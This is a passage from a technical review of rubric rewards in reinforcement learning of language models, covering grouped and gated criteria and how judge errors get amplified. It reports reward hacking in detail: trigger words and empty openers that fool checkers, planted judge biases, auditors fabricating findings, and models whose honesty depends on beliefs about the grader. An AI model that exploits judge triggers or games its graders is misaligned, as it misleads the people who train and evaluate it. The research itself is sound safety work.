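ProRubric, the paper's own method, also groups criteria but rewrites them. Under the weighted sum, a policy could make a net gain of about six points by deleting its most important advice and mentioning one extra item. Grouping removed the reward for merely mentioning the item. But deleting the advice still lost few points, possibly because many of the untrained policy's answers already failed the relevant group and could lose no more points there.

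The test predicts results less well in other subjects. Naming an item earned 2.4 points in general dialogue, 1.3 in creative and professional writing, and nothing in science. Training with the sum then lowered scores on a common measure of appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 7.1 in dialogue and 11.2 in science, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers explain the loss in science with a second edit, adding correct material that nobody asked for, which earned 10.8 points there. But the same edit earned 18.9 points in writing, where answers improved, and they say that improvement is still unexplained. The edit test seems useful for spotting a problem with a particular rubric, but not for predicting how much harm training will do.

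### Criteria that count only together

ProRubric starts from the idea that a medical protocol has phases, and that doing well in one part of a phase doesn't excuse failing another. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, rewrites each group as one description and gives it the sum of its criteria's weights. In the idealized version,

group verdict = product of the verdicts in the group

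reward = sum of (group weight × group verdict) / sum of the group weights

Here a verdict of 1 on a fault means the answer avoids it. One failed criterion makes the product 0, so the whole group earns no reward. Each description also ends with a failure clause, which states a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the answer fail the group whatever else it contains.

Grouping changes the price of each criterion. If the criteria hold independently of one another, raising pᵢ by a small amount raises the average reward by that amount times

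(group's share of the total weight) × (product of the other probabilities in the group)

Suppose the toddler rubric has two groups, triage with warning signs (weight 7) and hydration advice with the disclaimer (weight 3). A policy gives good warning signs 90% of the time but gets triage right only 20% of the time. The marginal reward for triage is then 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, up from 0.5 under the sum, while the marginal reward for warning signs falls from 0.2 to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Within any group, the criterion that the policy fails most often has the highest marginal reward. That criterion isn't always the hardest to learn, because a policy may also often fail an easy one that it hasn't discovered yet.

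The choice of groups can change which answer scores higher. With these two groups, answer A earns 0 because it has the right triage but no warning signs, and answer B earns 0.3 for its hydration advice and disclaimer. The answers tied before grouping, but now B wins even though its triage is wrong. Meeting one criterion can no longer make up for missing another in the same group, but points from one group can still make up for points lost in the other.

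The same weakness is visible in the paper's main example, a question from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorts its 32 criteria into four groups:

| Group | Weight | Share of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a possible emergency | 59 | 25% |
| Possible causes | 118 | 51% |
| Expected examinations and tests | 36 | 15% |
| Clear communication | 20 | 9% |

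An answer that fails to recognize the emergency can still earn 75% of the reward. The group of criteria on possible causes accounts for half the reward, twice as much as recognizing the emergency, because the original criteria on that theme had more total weight. Nobody decided separately that the group should count for half.

#### How far the method helped

On the 4-billion-parameter model, ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8, compared with 26.0 for the sum, and raised coverage to 35.0. On an 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness was 45.8, compared with 29.5. The policy's reply about the feverish baby was half as long and met both criteria.

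Strict conjunction doesn't seem essential. A version that gave partial credit for each group reached 36.3. Putting all the criteria into one group gave 36.9 but with lower coverage, probably because about two thirds of GRPO's groups of answers then had identical rewards and so gave the policy no learning signal. In science, grouping the original criteria alone, rewriting them individually, or scoring the whole list at once recovered at most 3.2 points. ProRubric, which both groups and rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5, so neither grouping nor rewriting alone was enough there.

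All the medical versions trained with a rubric reward and no drift penalty ended well below the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters, because adding material to satisfy another group still raised the reward. When judging without a rubric, GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model to ProRubric in 80% of clear decisions, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in only 33%. The researchers describe a trade-off between coverage and appropriateness, because the untrained model's cautious answers miss most of what the rubrics ask for. But the fine-tuned model mentioned earlier had about the same coverage as ProRubric and much higher appropriateness, so a policy doesn't have to sacrifice one for the other. Fine-tuning did lower the 8-billion-parameter version's score on GPQA-Diamond, the science test, by 12 points.

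### One criterion as a gate

A more direct remedy is to choose the criterion that matters most and multiply everything else by it. With triage as a gate, the toddler rule becomes

reward = t × (0.5 + 0.2s + 0.2h + 0.1d)

| Answer | Reward under the sum | Reward under the gate | Advantage under the sum | Advantage under the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, triage only | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.14 | +0.65 |
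| B, everything but triage | 0.5 | 0 | +0.14 | −0.97 |
| C, triage and warning signs | 0.7 | 0.7 | +1.26 | +1.30 |
| D, hydration advice only | 0.2 | 0 | −1.54 | −0.97 |

B's score falls from 0.5 to 0, and training now strongly discourages it. The gate also gives B and D the same score, although B is somewhat more useful.

The gate makes the triage verdict much more important. If the judge wrongly accepts B's triage, B's reward rises from 0.5 to 1.0 under the sum, but from 0 to 1.0 under the gate. One fooled call therefore adds twice as much. Whether this makes the gate worse depends on how often it happens. If the judge accepts B's triage 20% of the time, B's average reward is

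sum: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.6

gate: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2

Answer A earns 0.5 under either rule if the judge recognizes its triage. Under the sum, B therefore has a higher expected reward than A if it has any chance of fooling the judge, while under the gate it needs a chance above 50%. The gate is safer against occasional mistakes, but a policy also gains more under it by finding a phrase the judge nearly always accepts, because each percentage point added to B's chance of acceptance raises its expected reward by 0.01 under the gate and 0.005 under the sum.

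#### Gates in practice

Training systems use several kinds of gates. *CARE* (2026), a method that revises rubrics during training, multiplies the ordinary rubric reward by the verdicts on all the criteria that guard against reward hacking, so a response that fails any one of them gets a reward of 0.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, which trains models to answer questions about images, labels each criterion essential or additional and allows partial scores:

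reward = content gate × format gate × weighted sum of the scores

The content gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. The format gate is 0 for faults such as endless repetition. Compared with rewarding only correct final answers, the method raised the average over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2 across three sets of training data. The method also changes how the system checks criteria and scales scores, so we can't tell from these gains how much the gate contributed.

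Scaling makes this gate harder to analyze because the program stretches each criterion's scores across the group of answers before it applies the gate. Suppose the pass threshold is 0.5 and the group's scores on two essential criteria range from 0.92 to 0.98. The program turns 0.92 into 0.5 and 0.98 into 1. An answer with 0.92 on both then has two partial scores, so its entire reward is 0. The same answer might earn full marks in a weaker group, so nobody can calculate its reward from its own verdicts alone.

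The judge could also realistically be fooled into passing a gate. It judged 95% of criteria correctly on ordinary answers, but wrongly gave credit in 18% of cases on answers the researchers had designed to deceive it.

A gate can also prevent a policy from learning if the policy rarely passes it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical training guide, reports that an agent stopped gaming its reward once points for good behavior counted only with a correct answer, and advises developers to add such a gate instead of adjusting weights. It warns that the method worked because answers could be partly correct, which kept the gate open often enough. If a policy gets triage right only 5% of the time, the probability that a group of eight answers contains no correct triage is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. All eight rewards are then 0, so the policy learns nothing from that group about any criterion in the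 rubric. The guide suggests teaching the policy from examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks.

### Dependencies between criteria

A rubric may need several partial gates. Whether an answer uses its evidence well matters less if the evidence is false, and a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents such relations as a graph. An arrow from one criterion to another means that the second depends on the first, and the arrow's retention factor λ is the share of the second criterion's score that remains if the first isn't met. λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 when the second criterion doesn't apply unless the first is met.

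Their method, GEAR, starts with the judge's score p for each criterion, between 0 and 1, and calculates an adjusted score q. Where a criterion depends on one other,

q = p × (q of the condition + (1 − q of the condition) × λ)

If there are several conditions, the program multiplies by one such bracket for each. The reward is the usual weighted sum with q in place of p. This reduces to the ordinary sum when every λ is 1, while the conditions act as strict gates when every λ is 0 and the verdicts are 0 or 1.

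Suppose the other three toddler criteria all have triage as a strong prerequisite. When the triage verdict is 0, answer B keeps a fifth of its credit for those three criteria and earns 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the judge gives B's triage a score of 0.3, the credit for each of the other criteria is multiplied by 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and B earns 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.37. The reward changes gradually with the judge's confidence, while a strict gate would jump between 0 and 1.

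Lv and colleagues trained two models with each rule and averaged the scores over tests of medical advice, writing and legal reasoning:

| Combining rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Strict gates did worse than no gates. Lv and colleagues think these gates withhold deserved credit when the judge is unreliable. With many gates, these losses add up. If a criterion depends on a chain of three others and the judge wrongly rejects each of them 10% of the time, the criterion loses its credit in about 27% of deserving answers. This doesn't contradict the case for a single triage gate, but it suggests gating only on criteria the judge can decide reliably.

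The dependencies also have to be roughly right. On the medical test, the real graph scored 62.9, but a graph with randomly rearranged dependencies scored 55.8, below the sum's 56.7. A language model generated the dependencies, and human reviewers accepted 91.7% of a sample of 180, but they didn't check how many the model had missed.

The paper also reports that GEAR reduced the credit that passes through failed conditions by 96.5%. This is limited evidence for the method, because GEAR is designed to reduce this quantity and the measurement uses the same graph and judge scores as GEAR. Better evidence is that human readers, who didn't know which rule had produced each answer, preferred GEAR's answers to the sum's in 72.9% of the pairs with a clear preference.

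### Unequal gains from equal weights

So far the price of a criterion has been its weight, perhaps multiplied by a gate. The judge's accuracy also affects it. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define the reward gain of criterion k as

Δₖ = average score of answers that meet it − average score of answers that don't

In a weighted sum, the effective weight of criterion k is wₖΔₖ, where wₖ is its written weight and Δₖ is the gain, the amount by which meeting the criterion raises the judge's average verdict. When verdicts are 0 or 1, the gain is the share of deserving answers that the judge accepts minus the share of undeserving ones that it accepts. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of correct triages and 30% of wrong ones, but 98% of good hydration advice and 3% of bad. The gains are 0.5 for triage and 0.95 for hydration advice, so written weights of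 5 and 2 become effective weights of 2.5 and 1.9. If important criteria are also harder to judge, which seems likely in medicine, the sum gives them less relative weight than the written weights suggest.

The obvious correction is to rescale the scores so that every criterion has the same gain. Fan and colleagues tried this with known correct verdicts, and it made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups of answers in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. To explain this, they split the difference between two answers' rewards into three parts:

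reward difference = B + G + E

B is the difference that would remain if all gains were equal, and E is the judge's remaining error. G is positive when the criteria that only the better answer meets have larger gains than those that only the worse one meets, so unequal gains can help or harm. The original scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when G was positive and 86.4% when it was negative. Rescaling removes G but divides by the gain, which magnifies the errors on criteria where the judge barely distinguishes good answers from bad.

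Fan and colleagues instead limit how much one score can matter. Their scores are the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so a very confident judge can produce extreme values. For each group of answers, a program finds the middle of the low scores, c₋, and the middle of the high scores, c₊, and then computes

limited score = min(c₊, max(c₋, score))

This raised the share of exactly correct orders to 77.2%. In training, it raised Mistral-7B's score on WritingBench from 43.3 to 52.2, compared with 45.8 from averaging the unlimited scores. The paper acknowledges that no rule based only on the judge's scores can guarantee the right order.

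However, their definition of the right order doesn't address compensation. An answer ranks higher if it meets more criteria, each counted equally, so answer B would rank above answer A. The method makes a sum reflect the number of criteria met more accurately, which is useful only if that number is what the developer cares about.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, deal with difficulty more directly, using a model from educational testing. It assumes that

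probability of meeting a criterion = Φ(a × (quality − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, b is the criterion's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates good answers from bad. The reward is the estimate of an answer's quality that best explains its verdicts, assuming most answers are near average. A surprising verdict, such as a pass on a hard criterion, moves this estimate more than an expected one. In one training run per rule, the policy trained with this reward met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than the one trained with a weighted sum, and 2.8 to 5.6 points more of the hard ones. These gains measure something like coverage and don't show whether the answers were more appropriate. Meeting an extra criterion always raises the estimate, so easy criteria keep some value. The model also assumes that all criteria measure one shared quality.

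### When the rule moves into the judge's prompt

These methods also differ in how much a developer can prove about them. Yazdani and colleagues use a neural network to predict each criterion's difficulty and keep updating it during training, so a developer can prove that meeting another criterion raises the reward, but not by how much. ProRubric's rule is harder to inspect. Its equations multiply separate verdicts, but in the actual system the judge reads a description of the whole group and returns one verdict, so the program gets no separate verdict on whether the triage was right.

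Suppose the triage verdict is 0, or would be if the judge gave one. A reader can then prove the following about the toddler reward:

| Combining rule | Highest possible reward with a triage verdict of 0 |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.5 |
| Triage as a strong prerequisite in GEAR | 0.1 |
| Triage as a gate | 0 |
| Groups described in the judge's prompt | No limit below 1, because there is no triage verdict |
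| One score for the whole list | No limit below 1, for the same reason |

A log of verdicts also becomes less informative, because it records that an answer failed a group but not which of the group's ten criteria caused the failure.

Developers may not have to accept this loss. Lv and colleagues tested both arrangements with the same dependencies. Writing the conditions into the text of each criterion and adding up the verdicts raised the average score from 66.5 to 70.2. Keeping the criteria separate and applying the conditions in the formula raised it to 73.3. In their experiments, training with the more readable rule also produced the better policy, although they didn't measure appropriateness on criteria like the physicians'.

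*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes no version in which a program multiplies the separate verdicts, so its results can't settle whether a readable conjunction in code would work as well as one in the prompt. Two results give some reason to doubt that it would. Gunjal and colleagues' implicit method, which gives one score for the whole list, matched ProRubric on appropriateness without any instruction that criteria must hold together. In the edit test, its reward also fell by 4.5 points when an answer recommended a needless high-risk test, although no criterion prohibited one. The judge apparently applied medical judgment beyond the listed criteria once it had to assess the whole answer. A formula that combines verdicts on those criteria can't do the same, because none of the verdicts records the needless test.

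## Which judge errors training finds and amplifies

A combining rule depends on the verdicts it receives, and some of them will be wrong. In the earlier example, answer B scored highest in its group because the judge accepted "see a doctor if you are worried" as correct triage. One such mistake among thousands of verdicts does little harm, but it matters much more if the policy learns to write that sentence whenever a parent asks about a sick child.

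### Random errors and errors with a trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A random error depends only on whether the answer is right. For example, a judge might accept 5% of wrong triages, however the policy words them. A systematic error depends on something in the prompt or the answer, such as a keyword. The random error rate stays the same throughout training, but the systematic error rate can change as the policy's answers change.

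*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, defines a false positive as exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Some systematic errors have no such trigger. If the answer key for one mathematics problem is wrong, the policy may learn the wrong answer to that problem, but this does not increase its reward on other problems. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm an error does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it.

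### What the error rates predict

For random errors, a single number predicts a lot. It is the reward gain from the previous section, now applied to a whole answer. Correct answers lose reward only through false negatives and wrong answers gain it only through false positives, so with rewards of 0 or 1 the gain is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Statisticians call this difference Youden's index, J. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that guesses at random, and negative for a judge that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the policy can learn only from this difference. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, so the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong answers by J/σ.

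Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones, often because they used unexpected notation. A language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

rule checker: J = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896

language-model judge: J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502

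If half of the policy's answers are correct, the gap in advantage is 1.80 with the rule checker, 1.02 with the judge, and 2 with a perfect checker. The judge therefore provides a little over half as much learning signal as the rule checker.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for a whole training run. If p is the share of wrong answers and η the learning rate, their model of GRPO gives

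rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

The last factor is small when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so learning is slow at both ends. A policy that never writes a correct answer can't learn at all. Otherwise the sign of J determines the direction:

| J | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Learning: wrong answers gradually disappear |
| 0 | Drift: no systematic change |
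| Below 0 | Collapse: wrong answers take over |

The model predicts that, as long as J is positive, errors change how long training takes but not its final result. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs while randomly corrupting the rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

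Experiments give less support to the prediction that only speed changes. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that in runs on school mathematics, the accuracy gap between clean and corrupted rewards persisted even with much more computation. Two judges with the same J can also produce different results. Gupta and Joshi report that with J at 0.3, Rad and colleagues' policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

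Some policies don't follow the formula even when the errors are random. In one experiment in the synthesis, flipping the rewards for 30% of questions made a Llama model collapse, although J was 0.4. In another, a Qwen mathematics model trained on random rewards, with a J of 0, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. The training algorithm may have strengthened habits the Qwen model already had, or the model may have seen the test problems before, since it could complete 54.6% of them from the first 60% of the text. This is a reason for caution about the whole field, because 44 of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

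### How a judge with a high J can ruin training

The formula for J assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of acceptance. This assumption fails when a particular feature of an answer triggers the judge's error. In an invented example, most of the policy's answers to parents' questions are careful, but 2% contain a reassuring phrase that makes the judge accept any triage. The judge makes no other mistakes.

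| | Careful answers | Answers with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Share at the start | 98% | 2% |
| Correct triage | 60% | 5% |
| Average reward if the phrase always works | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Average reward if the phrase works half the time | 0.60 | 0.53 |

At the start, the judge accepts only 4.6% of wrong answers, so J is 0.95, higher than for the rule checker on MATH-500. But every answer containing the phrase earns full marks, and about 15% of groups of eight answers will include one. Unless the careful answers improve quickly, training makes the phrase increasingly common. If all answers end up like the ones with the phrase, correct triage falls from 59% to 5%.

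J also falls, from 0.95 to 0, because the judge eventually accepts every wrong answer. It never becomes negative, because this judge never rejects a correct answer. The formula therefore predicts learning or, at worst, no change, even as accuracy collapses.

In the last row of the table, the phrase works only half the time, so it scores lower on average than a careful answer and training discourages it. The judge's average error rate matters less here than whether the phrase scores higher than a careful answer.

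### Triggers planted in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues tested triggers on sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always check whether an answer is right. They deliberately added errors to the program and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO. Before training, the models answered 20.6% and 16.2% of the questions correctly. The table gives their accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

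| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with the word "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with the word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

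Qwen lost only 3.4 points when trained with a checker that randomly accepted half of all wrong answers. Training with a checker that accepted answers containing the word "python" destroyed its ability to do the task, even though few of its early answers contained the word.

The two keywords had different effects because each model learned a style of answer along with its keyword. With "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic. Almost every answer then earned a reward of 1, so the reward differences within groups disappeared and progress stopped. With "python", the model wrote what looked like a program and its output, but it made up the number. Training rewarded this style over working through the sum, so the model lost the ability to do so.

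#### Which triggers cause a collapse

To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the average advantage that answers containing it would have under the correct reward. A positive value means that the trigger tends to occur in better answers. They then trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

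| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of answers at the start | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |

A common phrase associated with wrong answers led to collapse. A rarer phrase with nearly the same association died out before spreading, and the policy learned almost normally. Phrases associated with correct answers spread whether they were common or rare, and led to plateaus.

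The trigger's reliability also mattered. When "python" earned the false reward only half the time, the policies didn't learn to use it and learned the task almost as well as with a perfect checker. At 80%, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage. That can't be the whole reason, because conditional advantage depends on the correct rewards, not on how often the trigger works. It seems more likely that ordinary answers soon became right more than half the time and so earned more than the trigger.

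#### Why a test before training can mislead

In several of these results, a checker's initial error rate was a poor guide to how well training would go. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse training, especially for OLMo. This is probably because the reward pushed the policy towards consistently high or consistently low answers.

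The rate can also mislead in the other direction. One checker rejected every answer in English, so its J was close to 0 at first, which predicts almost no learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved. OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector.

Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty checker did it no harm. A developer can't certify a judge as safe for every policy, or even for later versions of the same one.

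Using the correct checker on one step in ten prevented most of the loss from plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policies kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. For rubrics, the nearest equivalent to a correct checker would be a much better judge, which could have its own triggers.

The tasks were simple sums and the researchers chose the errors, although a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same three outcomes. Exploitable errors still have no theory comparable to the one for J, and Gupta and Joshi call this the largest gap in the field.

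### Errors that occur without planting

Real checkers also have systematic errors, but training doesn't always amplify them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied short programming tasks whose tests accept the same wrong programs every time. According to the synthesis, these errors inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.20 points, and false positives did not increase over 800 steps. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is usually useless for the next, which may be why the policy didn't learn a general way to exploit the errors.

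Language-model judges can have triggers that get an answer accepted on almost any question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with a reference answer and replied yes or no. The policy's answers shrank to a standard opening of fewer than 30 tokens with no solution, and the judge kept accepting them. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of the outputs became the same short phrase.

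Zhao and colleagues then gave ten replies with no content to a range of judges, on five sets of questions. On average, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6%, and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These models date from 2024, and newer judges may do better. A normal accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. On 500 ordinary answers, the Qwen judge agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did (0.88 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Nobody had tested it on empty answers because ordinary models rarely write them.

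Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes was not a reliable defense. It lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter version's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference, worked very well on mathematics. This would be harder to do for a triage criterion, which depends on what the parent asked.

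To repair the judge, the researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these as wrong answers and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty replies, although none of them had appeared in its training data, and it agreed with people as well as before. But Gupta and Joshi note that the repaired judge was tested only on fixed answers, and no policy was trained against it.

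Another study in their synthesis trained against a repaired judge. The repair prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives, but a new search still found inputs that fooled repaired judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Repairs can therefore remove known triggers, which may be enough for one training run, but this doesn't rule out others.

### Biases planted in a rubric judge

A rubric judge's mistakes are harder to study than an arithmetic checker's because nobody knows the true quality of each answer, the judge may have many biases at once, and researchers often notice exploitation only after it has become widespread. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known biases in a rubric reward in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their setup is called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based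 RL).

One judge scores the answer against the rubric in the usual way. A second judge looks only for a chosen feature and returns 1 if it is present. The policy receives

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The researchers used four features: specific words (a lexical bias), phrases of blessing (tone), explicit praise of the answer itself (self-praise), and a particular layout (format). They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instructions with detailed requirements. Each run used one feature, for a total of eight runs. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B.

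Because the two scores are separate, the researchers could see when the policy began to optimize for the bonus. They defined the onset as the first step at which two measurements had both passed their thresholds: the average gap between the total reward and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step. The table below gives the full range in brackets.

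#### When the policy found each bias

Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. Wang and colleagues explain the difference by how often the feature occurred in good answers early on. They measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers / odds of the feature in other answers

A successful answer is one with a rubric score above 0.5. If 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful answers contained the feature, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.11, and the odds ratio would be 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers. The last column compares each model with one trained on the same data without a bias, using an instruction-following test for VerInstruct and HealthBench scores for the medical runs.

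| Data | Bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | −9.6 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | −6.0 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | −6.0 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | −11.3 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | −3.0 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | −4.2 |
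| VerInstruct | Tone | | None | |
| HealthBench | Format | | None | |

Within each dataset, the policy found a bias sooner when its odds ratio was higher. This makes sense because training that rewards good answers also reinforces whatever tends to occur in them. When the ratio is low, ordinary training discourages the feature until the policy has produced it often enough for the bonus to outweigh this effect. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 did not affect the order, though a larger bonus led to earlier onset. But there are only six data points, and the two latest onsets are both for self-praise.

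The biases that the policy found last also did the most damage. Both self-praise runs ended with lower scores than the untrained model. This fits the arithmetic experiments, where triggers associated with wrong answers caused the collapses and those associated with correct answers caused plateaus. A developer who stops looking for exploitation after the first hundred steps would miss the worst cases.

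No hacking appeared in the remaining two runs, which tested the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely writes blessings in reply to technical instructions, or uses the chosen layout in medical advice, and that it might still have found both biases with much longer training. A run that shows no exploitation may therefore just have been too short, as the VerInstruct run with self-praise would have been if it had ended at step 400.

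#### How fast it spread afterwards

Wang and colleagues distinguish discoverability (how soon the policy finds a bias) from exploitability (how quickly it then makes use of it). In five of the six runs with hacking, the feature's rate rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the format feature on VerInstruct.

The layout probably spread slowly because it was hard for such a small model to write. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the specific words 100% of the time, the blessings 98.7%, self-praise 95%, and the layout only 66%. The layout took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, even when they increased the bonus. This explanation is based on only one slow-spreading bias, but if it is right, a more capable policy would exploit the same judge faster.

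#### Detecting exploitation from the training log

The same work introduces an agent that searches training logs for exploitation. The agent can see the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut the policy might be using, writes code to count it, and narrows down the step at which the shortcut began.

The best version used Qwen3.5-plus and detected hacking in all six runs. Its estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average. Most of this error came from the format run, where it chose step 383 instead of 301, though 383 is still within the range of plausible onsets. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, also detected hacking in every run, but its onset estimates were off by an average of 45 steps with Sonnet and 46 with Opus. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed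 three of the six runs. An answer that praises itself may not look strange unless it is compared with other recent answers, nearly all of which do the same.

These figures measure how well the agent dates hacking that has occurred, but not its false alarm rate on healthy runs. Each run also had one planted bias, while a natural judge may have several that become visible at different times.

### Learning to please the judge in general

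A policy can mislead a judge through the content of its answers as well as through surface features. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a Claude model to look for hidden faults in other models. When the reward scored each investigation separately, the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or describe conclusions it had not established. Asking a judge to compare two investigations worked better.

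A policy might even learn the more general strategy of working out what the judge rewards and producing it. This is hard to detect from behavior, because a model that optimizes for the judge's approval and one that optimizes for doing the task well give the same answers whenever the judge rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by changing what a model believes about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking if its behavior depends on these beliefs.

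They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain way of writing loops in Python and the developer prefers another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The measure is

grader gap = share of answers in the first style when the grader prefers it − share when the developer prefers it

If the first copy used the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favor. A model that sided with the developer would have a negative gap. If the documents had only made the style more familiar, both copies would use it equally often and the gap would be about zero.

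The researchers applied this test at several stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early to the late stages. The gaps stayed small when the documents set users, developers and the law against one another, without a grader. So the model had become more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more obedient.

The effect also appeared in a test of honesty, in which a model had to promise not to use a tool that it needed for its task. Whether the model kept its promise depended on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, and this dependence was much stronger in the late version than in the early one. A high score on an honesty test could therefore mean only that the model expected the grader to reward honesty.

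To check the method, the researchers measured a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to exploit its rewards. That model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less in a second model, which Redwood judged to have learned the behavior less strongly.

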